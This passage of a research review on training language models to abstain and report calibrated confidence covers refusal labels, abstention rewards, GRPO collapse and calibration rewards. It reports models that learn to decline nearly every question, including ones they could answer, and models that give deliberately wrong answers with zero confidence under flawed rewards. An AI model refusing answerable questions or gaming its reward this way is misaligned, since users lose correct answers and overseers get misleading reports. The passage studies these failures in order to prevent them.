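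Both methods average over the claims an answer makes and ignore what it leaves out. A biography consisting of one safe sentence can score 100%, and a vague claim like "born in autumn" is safer than an exact date. Every claim also counts equally, so a wrong drug dose lowers the score no more than a wrong birthplace.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared training for helpfulness with training for factuality in a general-purpose assistant built on Llama-2 70B. Preference training for helpfulness made the model's answers longer, and its biographies averaged 24.6 correct and 35.0 incorrect claims. Training on factuality alone produced biographies that were 22% shorter, with 19.8 correct and 23.9 incorrect claims. On general instructions, a judge model chose the factuality-trained version over the helpfulness-trained one only 41% of the time.

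Lin and colleagues identified the instructions that call for facts and changed the training only for those. They first trained the model on its own answers to these instructions instead of human ones, then on factuality pairs alongside the helpfulness pairs. The resulting model produced 25.9 correct and 28.5 incorrect claims and won 51% of the comparisons. It still gave less detail about obscure people, which is reasonable if it has little information about them. FActScore normally penalises answers with fewer than ten claims, but Lin and colleagues left the penalty out and relied on the helpfulness test to detect answers with too little detail.

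They also showed that more accurate training text can make a model less accurate. With access to retrieved documents, Llama-2 7B wrote biographies in which 55% of the claims were correct, compared with 39% from memory. Training the model to prefer the retrieval-aided biographies over those written from memory reduced its accuracy without retrieval to 23.5%, because it learned to write in the same detail without the documents that had supplied the details. When both biographies were written from memory and the preferred one was chosen using FActScore, accuracy was 41.6%.

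When a model is trained on pairs of whole biographies, the preferred one usually contains errors too, and training makes those errors more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores each sentence separately, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

### Outdated labels and spreading refusals

Refusal labels are based on what a model knew before training, but training changes what it knows. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions that it already answered most reliably. Accuracy rose on 69% of the questions that the model had answered correctly less than half the time. Not all of them became reliably correct, but labeling them "I don't know" before training would have taught the model to decline some questions that it was about to get right. The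 paper identifies this conflict as a major cause of over-abstention.

The labels also don't transfer from one model to another. *KARL* (2026) points out that developers have to question each new model extensively to find out what it knows, and that the labels stay fixed while the model changes. In borderline cases, two birthday questions can look almost identical, yet one is labelled with a date and the other with a refusal. If the model can't detect the difference in its own knowledge, it may learn to decline birthday questions in general, just as it can learn to guess the answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by basing the labels on the model's internal beliefs.

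Recent studies test models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used equal numbers of each to compare ways of matching fine-tuning data to a model's knowledge. The version that identified the most unanswerable questions also refused most often in a separate test of factual accuracy.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) put 1,000 questions to models that could draw on retrieved documents as well as memory. Two of the models had abstention training called Trust-Align:

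| | 3B before | 3B after | 7B before | 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 35.7% | 89.3% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 49.1% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 24.5% |

After training, both models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions. The 3B model declined 395 of them. Before training, it had answered 43% of those 395 correctly, so it lost about 170 correct answers. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves a model along the trade-off between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

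The benchmark also included *Abstain-R1* (2026), a 3B model given supervised refusal training and then reinforcement learning. It too declined more questions than before, but it still attempted at least 78.7% of the answerable ones.

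## Reinforcement learning that rewards admitting ignorance

Reinforcement learning avoids outdated refusal labels because it scores new attempts throughout training. But rewarding only correct answers discourages models from saying "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites tests on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 question sets, in which fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though that average covers only two pairs of models. Several groups have since tried rewards that assign abstention its own value.

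### The three-way reward

A correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1, and an abstention earns r, a number between −1 and 1 that the developer chooses. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering therefore pays better than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, or

p > (1 + r)/2

With r = −0.25, the model should answer whenever it is more than 37.5% likely to be right. With r = 0 the threshold is 50%, and with r = 0.3 it is 65%. This is the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' penalty for errors, on a different scale.

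The model never calculates p during training. Most of these studies use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to one question and the training program compares each reward with the group's mean. Answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose that of four answers, two are wrong, one is an abstention and one is correct. With r = 0, the comparison is:

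| Answer | Three-way reward | Difference from mean (−0.25) | 0/1 reward | Difference from mean (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +1.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Abstention | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

The three-way reward makes the abstention more likely, while the 0/1 reward discourages it as much as an error. If the other three answers had all been correct, the mean would have been 0.75 and the three-way reward would have discouraged the abstention too. The model can therefore learn to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labelling those questions.

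The model can learn when to abstain only from a group that contains both abstentions and other answers. Without any abstentions, training has none to make more likely, and when every answer is an abstention, every reward equals the mean, so the model doesn't change.

### Fewer errors, and some lost answers

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied the reward with r = 0 to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with a larger Llama model judging the answers. For comparison, they also trained models with a right/wrong reward, which gives −1 to abstentions as well as errors, and with a version of R-Tuning. Without access to documents, the average results over the four sets were:

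| Training | Llama correct | Llama wrong | Llama declined | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right/wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The right/wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. With the three-way reward, Llama made less than half as many errors as before training, and its share of correct answers fell by only about one point. When it answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38%. Qwen's share of correct answers fell by about four points, but it still answered almost twice as many questions correctly as after R-Tuning.

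The improvement partly carried over to other question sets. Llama's error rate fell from 44.5% to 16.3% on CRAG, but only from 49.2% to 30.9% on Natural Questions, a set it had not trained on.

Having the model make new attempts during training seems to reduce errors. In tests where Llama could read retrieved documents, direct preference optimization on a fixed set of pairs left an average error rate of 51%. Refreshing the pairs between rounds lowered it to 32% at best, and a further round raised it again. GRPO lowered the error rate to 19%. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 earlier attempts, but this did not reduce errors further.

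In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) first checked whether such training was necessary. They told 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even though a model facing a 100-point penalty should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. This result may not describe current models, because the slightly newer ones in Kalai and colleagues' tests did respond to a stated threshold, though not enough.

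Reinforced Hesitation uses the same scoring as Kalai and colleagues' proposal, but as a training reward. An error loses λ points, so answering raises the expected score when the probability of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The method trains a separate copy of a model for each value of λ. On difficult competition mathematics, Qwen3.5-4B got 11.4% of problems wrong with no penalty. With λ = 1, it got 6.25% wrong and still solved 87.6%. With λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Compared with no penalty, it gave up roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

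An abstention can also trigger a query to another model. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each problem to the most cautious copy first and moved on to a less cautious one whenever it abstained. The sequence solved 90% of the mathematics problems with an average of 1.58 queries, close to the 91% that the unpenalised model reached by majority vote over 16 attempts, but errors rose back to 10%. Without the unpenalised copy at the end, the sequence got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, almost the same as the λ = 1 copy alone.

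### Choosing the reward for abstaining

In principle, r lets a developer set how cautious the model is. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried four values on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, using Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B:

| r | Threshold | Granite correct | Granite wrong | Granite declined | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
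|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of less than ten points could be due to chance, but the large changes are clear. Qwen gradually became more cautious, while Granite went from answering almost everything to answering nothing, so a value of r that suits one model can stop another from answering at all.

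Before reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems, so the groups almost never contained an abstention to reward, and after training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know", and applied reinforcement learning with r = −0.5. The resulting model got 35% right and 26% wrong and declined 39%. They count this as a success because errors fell by about half from the original model's 54%. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning produced a model that got 66% right and 34% wrong. That model averages 0.32 points per problem on the three-way reward, while the one that abstains averages −0.11.

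In other experiments, changing r had very little effect. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with r = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and tested each on three question sets. The threshold ranged from 25% to 75%, but the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

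One possible reason is a detail of GRPO. After subtracting the mean, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes information about how large they were. Take a group of seven abstentions worth 0 and one wrong answer worth −λ. The mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer ends up with a score of

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

for every λ. A single correct answer in the same group would score +2.65. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that once a model rarely answers, GRPO therefore treats every penalty as if it were 1. It then trains the model to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a threshold of 90%. More generally, the size of r matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes. This can't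 be the whole explanation, since Jha and colleagues also used GRPO and saw large changes.

Ideally, one model would adjust its caution to the user's needs. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this by varying λ during training and stating its value in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points across the range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies.

### Collapse into constant abstention

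Granite declined every question at r = 0.3 because it could answer only about 45 to 49% of the medical questions correctly. When the threshold is above a model's overall accuracy, declining everything earns more than answering everything, and the model can learn this before it learns which questions are worth answering. Qwen was right about 65 to 67% of the time, so answering everything was never clearly worse than declining everything.

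The same pattern appears in Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments on logic puzzles that ask which of five to seven people always lie. A small Qwen model could solve about 84% of them. With λ = 20, which sets the threshold at 95%, it eventually declined every puzzle. With λ = 10, a threshold of 91%, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, when it still declined more than 95% of the hard ones.

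A faulty grader can have the same effect by making a model look less accurate than it is. Wei and colleagues tried replacing their judge model with a program that checked for an exact match to the reference answer, and the program marked many correct answers wrong because they were worded differently. The model trained with this grader declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right.

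Che and colleagues explain why a model that has collapsed may stay that way. If the model answers with probability a, the effect of training on that decision is proportional to a × (1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. Developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the original model, but its effect on the decision shrinks by the same factor, so it may not reverse the collapse. During the collapse, the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement.

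Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal. They followed 500 easy questions that the model got right 94 to 97% of the time when made to answer. In all three runs, the median probability of answering these questions dropped from almost 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When they removed the rewards for the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on hard questions had taught it to refuse in general, as fine-tuning on refusal labels can.

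A 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and refused to answer for about 6,000 more before it resumed answering many of the questions. Recovery is possible, but few developers would train for that long after an apparent failure. Che and colleagues had both models choose between answering and refusing at a fixed point, and did not test refusals in a model's own words.

TruthRL did not collapse in this way. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward on average than abstaining, particularly with retrieved documents. With documents, the models trained on the right/wrong reward did get 54% and 60% of CRAG's test questions right. Without documents, they got only 35% and 43% right, below the 50% threshold, yet the TruthRL models still answered about 34% and 55% of the questions, so low accuracy evidently does not always lead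 to collapse.

### Changing the objective

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed in several tasks. The reward is 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, and 0 for an error, so an attempt has the higher expected reward only when the chance of success is above c. In a maze where the program could head for the goal or retreat to a safe square, ordinary training worked only for a narrow range of c. The program stopped retreating when c was 0.1 and always retreated when c was 0.3 or more.

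They kept the order of preference but trained the model to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. Raising the probability of success from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so the model has a strong incentive not to give up entirely.

This also changes the ideal behaviour. Suppose the model is right with probability p when it tries a question. The formula is highest if the model always answers when p ≥ c, and answers a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time when p < c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, whereas under the original reward it should never answer. The method therefore allows some guessing to protect against collapse, but the protection is incomplete because the model still learns nothing from a group made up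 entirely of abstentions.

Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on mathematics with five values of c, each paired with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult competition, the 4B model got 79.1% of problems wrong under the most optimistic instruction and 8.9% under the most careful one, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. A single model can therefore learn to vary its caution on request, which Mohamadi and colleagues had achieved only weakly. The two studies used different training objectives and prompt wording, so it isn't clear which explains the stronger result.

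The behaviour extended beyond mathematics. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions on history, medicine and geography, the model scored an F1 of 0.677 under the careful instruction and 0.472 under a more optimistic one. An ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen3 4B scored 0.590. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. Mohamadi and colleagues also found that caution learned on one set of medical questions carried over to another.

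In Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback with the new objective even increased the win rate. A model wins by uncovering every safe square within a limited number of turns, and its fallback is to avoid the mines without finishing. After ordinary training with no reward for the fallback, the model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With c = 0.5 and the new objective, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that learning to play safely led it to positions that were easier to win from. With the same c but the ordinary objective, the model neither won nor hit a mine in any game. They did not test the method on coding agents or other long tasks.

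### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

A plain "I don't know" looks the same whether or not the model has a good reason for it, so *Abstain-R1* also rewards the explanation. It deals with questions that are clear but lack information needed to answer them, such as how long a journey takes when the speed isn't given. It rewards the model for abstaining on these questions and for correctly identifying what is missing, and it rewards correct answers to answerable questions.

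This should discourage blanket refusal, since a complete question has no missing information to identify. *Abstain-R1* reports that after this training, the 3B model handled unanswerable questions about as well as larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1. But the reward requires training questions labeled with what is missing. It also doesn't directly address gaps in a model's memory. For example, a question about Kalai's birthday is complete even if the model doesn't know the answer.

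### Abstaining without training for it

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers may not need to train models to abstain. Their method first trains the model with an ordinary right/wrong reward. A separate program then withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold, as in Moon's experiments. Developers can change how many questions the system answers by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the model.

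A system can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so they compared methods at equal *coverage*, the share of questions answered. If TruthRL answered half of the questions, the program also let through only the half of the answers with the highest confidence estimates, which came from a probe of the model's internal numbers. The table shows the percentage of answers given that were wrong, averaged over three models and three question sets. UCPO, another reinforcement learning method, adjusts the reward for abstaining during training.

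| Method | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage (r = 0) | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The abstention training itself | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Original model with the probe | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| Accuracy training, then the probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

The two-stage method has a large advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO but is close to tied with TruthRL. Across three values of r, it had fewer errors than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of its advantage came from Qwen3 8B, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

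Zhang and colleagues found that 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A filter that sampled several answers from the original model and checked whether they agreed in meaning did just as well, at 84.6%. TruthRL's remaining advantage over that filter came from better answers, which ordinary accuracy training can also produce.

The outside program also has drawbacks. The probe needs a set of the model's answers marked right or wrong, and developers have to refit it after each round of training. Moon's experiments suggest that a threshold set on one kind of question may fail on another. Results also depend on the source of the confidence estimate. In experiments by Mohamadi et al. and Arora et al., models trained to abstain mostly did better than models that stated their own confidence and abstained below a threshold. Withholding a finished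 answer also does not help in a task like Minesweeper, where the harm comes from a single wrong move along the way.

For questions with one checkable answer, Che and colleagues also recommend leaving the decision to abstain until the model is in use. In training, the model would learn to answer every question and report its confidence accurately. The developer would then apply a threshold to that confidence.

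## Training models to state accurate confidence

When a model only answers or declines, the user learns only whether the model's confidence met a threshold that someone else chose. If the model states the probability that its answer is right, users can choose their own threshold. A quiz player should accept a date that is 60% likely to be right, but a pharmacist should not accept a dose that is 60% likely to be right.

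*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told three models they could say "I don't know" to questions about obscure facts. Given the same instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 70% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. When GPT-5 mini stated its confidence in each answer, software could control the share of questions answered by keeping only the most confident answers. The most confident 56% of answers were wrong 32% of the time, compared with 53% when the model answered almost everything.

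A model's confidence can also determine when it uses a tool. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, retrieved documents only when a model's confidence was low. On a set of trivia questions, they got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the retrievals.

### Scoring a stated probability

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

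ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The *Brier score* is the average of (q − correct)², where q is the stated confidence and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
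| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.15 | 3 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.84 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 1.92/10 = 0.192.

Now suppose the model says "50%" about all ten answers. Its ECE drops to a perfect 0 because half of the answers are right, but its stated confidence no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score reflects this loss and worsens to 0.25. In general, a model with accuracy a that always states a has a Brier score of a × (1 − a), which is a useful baseline.

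A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.78 for the data in the table and 0.5 for the model whose confidence is always 50%.

### Building the Brier score into the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

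correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the confidence, and it is zero only when q = p. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average if the stated confidence is 80%, and 0.60 if it is 100%. An answer with a 30% chance would earn only 0.09, even with accurately stated confidence.

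The reward needs the correctness term because, without it, the model could earn the maximum reward of 0 by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. An answer with probability p of being correct would earn at most −p × (1 − p) in expectation.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to make many answers uncertain. They compared RLCR with an ordinary reward for correct answers, and with a second 7B model trained to predict which of the first model's answers were right.

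| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

After training for correctness alone, the model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its share of wrong answers, as happens when a model always claims near-certainty. RLCR made the model's stated confidence informative with little loss of accuracy, but the drop in ECE makes the improvement look larger than it is. Always stating 62% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.235, so most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 could have come from learning its average accuracy, while a smaller part came from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

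On mathematics, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy. The second model had the same ECE and a slightly better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.17, but it requires running two large models. Fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR lowered ECE to 0.08, but it also reduced accuracy on unrelated question sets to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone.

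The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. On HotpotQA, leaving out the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and more than halved the length of its replies. Asking the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Weighting several attempts by their stated confidence gave better answers than a simple majority vote.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

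Small changes to the reward formula can encourage deliberate errors. If the squared error counts double, an answer with an accurately stated confidence of p receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which receives a reward of zero.

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to do this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with several rewards, including one based on the log score, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The table gives the model's accuracy on easy and hard questions from a modified HotpotQA, and on easy problems from the mathematics set DeepMath.

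| Reward | Deliberate errors pay if p is below | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness − squared error (RLCR) | Never | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness − 2 × squared error | 50% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log score | 65% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Minus squared error only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

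With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. In some cases a model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, much like the models that learned to abstain every time under three-way rewards. But the doubled penalty did almost no damage on another mathematics set, BigMath, so a flawed reward does not always cause this behaviour.

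Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' penalty for errors. Suppose a program picks a threshold t at random after the model states q, and counts the answer only if q is above t. A right answer then earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2, exactly half of the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains one model for all thresholds, while Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate copy for each penalty. Tan and colleagues prove that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds with a finite total gives a reward under which a model never gains by making deliberate errors.

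A developer can choose a weighting that penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. RLCR penalises both equally. With unequal weightings, the trained models' confidence mostly shifted in the expected direction. Penalising overconfidence more heavily could be useful in medicine, where claiming too much certainty may do more harm. But a reward that passes the theoretical test can still train a model poorly. One such reward left accuracy on easy DeepMath problems at 33%, about 20 percentage points lower than when the model was trained for correctness alone.

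### Confidence that matches the model's own uncertainty

RLCR compares confidence with an answer key, but a model that learned a wrong birthday from a misprint could honestly report close to 100% confidence in it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a reply faithful when each claim sounds as certain as the model is. It scores a reply as 1 minus the average gap between how decisively the reply states each claim and the model's confidence in that claim. Researchers usually estimate that confidence by sampling several answers and checking how often they agree.

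Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models at Yale and Google to be faithful in this sense. Their method, RLMF, works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question and gives a confidence for every sentence.
2. A program rewards confidences that match how consistently the model makes the same claim. Correct answers, agreement with the facts and proper formatting earn additional reward.
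3. The model estimates what share of its confidences were faithful. Its self-judgment scores Z = 1 − (estimated share − actual share)².
4. If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the program multiplies that part of its training signal by 1 + Z.

A faithful answer therefore counts up to twice as much when the model also recognises how faithful it was. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions about obscure facts and tested on ten question sets. They used a refined version of the score described in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), where 1 means perfect faithfulness, 0.5 means stated and actual confidence are unrelated, and 0 means they are reversed.

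| Model | Before training | Without step 4's multiplier | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 63%" over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure matches the result on Qwen, where ordinary training did not help at all. On Llama, the improvement was about 9%. Both trained models beat GPT-5 (0.61) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.70), which did not have this training and have since been replaced by newer models. Another model can then turn the confidence numbers into words such as "probably" with almost no loss of faithfulness.

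However, more faithful confidence can be less accurate. Llama's confidence reflected its own uncertainty better after RLMF than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but it was a less accurate predictor of whether its answers were correct, with a Brier score of 0.26 rather than 0.20 (lower is better).

### How other training shifts confidence

Training can change a model's confidence even if it never mentions confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the same mathematics problems. The first copy imitated correct solutions from a larger model. The second was trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns to match the larger model's probabilities for each token. Li and colleagues measured how concentrated each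 model's probabilities were on a few possible next tokens before, during and after its reasoning, rather than asking it to state its confidence.

The first column of results shows how well a model's confidence before reasoning predicted which problems it would solve. The other columns compare a vote among all of a model's attempts with a vote among the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all attempts | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
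|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model started out more confident on problems it went on to fail, but its confidence became informative once it had settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, early confidence was useful, but towards the end the model was more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. The imitation-trained model's confidence was the best guide to which attempts to abandon partway. Dropping low-confidence attempts raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 18.8% to 26.9%, using 30% of the tokens.

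These results come from one small model and one subject. Even so, a developer who switches training methods cannot assume that a confidence signal will keep working, or that it works at every point in the reasoning.

Xie and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for overconfidence after reinforcement learning. Imitation teaches a model to match how often each answer appears in its training data, while reinforcement learning keeps moving probability towards whichever answer gets slightly more reward. They started with Qwen3 4B, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. After they fine-tuned it on correct answers, including its own solutions to the open-ended tasks, its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. Their confidence measure also came from token probabilities, such as the probability of "Yes" when the model is asked whether an answer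 is correct. RLCR also uses reinforcement learning, but it made stated confidences more accurate, so the choice of reward seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model could learn to say "90%" without that number depending on anything inside it that tracks its chance of being right. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the number inside Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. They gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked how confident it was. The model might work out its confidence only when it has to state it, or it might already have done so while processing the answer.

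The evidence suggests that a model computes its confidence just after it answers, before it states that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal at the line break after the answer, in earlier layers than the signal at the point where the model states its confidence. Strengthening or weakening the earlier signal raised or lowered the stated confidence. When they copied the model's activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Changes one token later had no such effect. The signal also explained differences in stated confidence that the probabilities of the answer's tokens did not, which suggests that the model uses more than those probabilities to evaluate its answer.

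Other work finds a much weaker connection. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and both behavioural and internal signals of confidence. Small changes to the prompt also changed the models' stated confidence.

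These findings are compatible if models contain information about their chances of success that their stated confidence reflects poorly. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a probe of a forecasting model's internal state gave better-calibrated confidence than the model's own statements. Goodfire's AI platform ran those experiments with human feedback, so independent replication would be especially valuable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe of a model's state just before its answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure. Stated confidence and the calibrated measure drew on partly different information.

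The same probe distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues' experiments show that an internal signal influences the confidence Gemma states, but stated confidence can match that signal and still be inaccurate. For small models without calibration training, a stated "95%" seems to be more a stock phrase than a report of an internal estimate. Training can make the number more informative, though it is unclear whether it teaches the model to use its internal signal better or changes the signal itself.

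### Confidence on unfamiliar subjects

Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six other question sets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. The average results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
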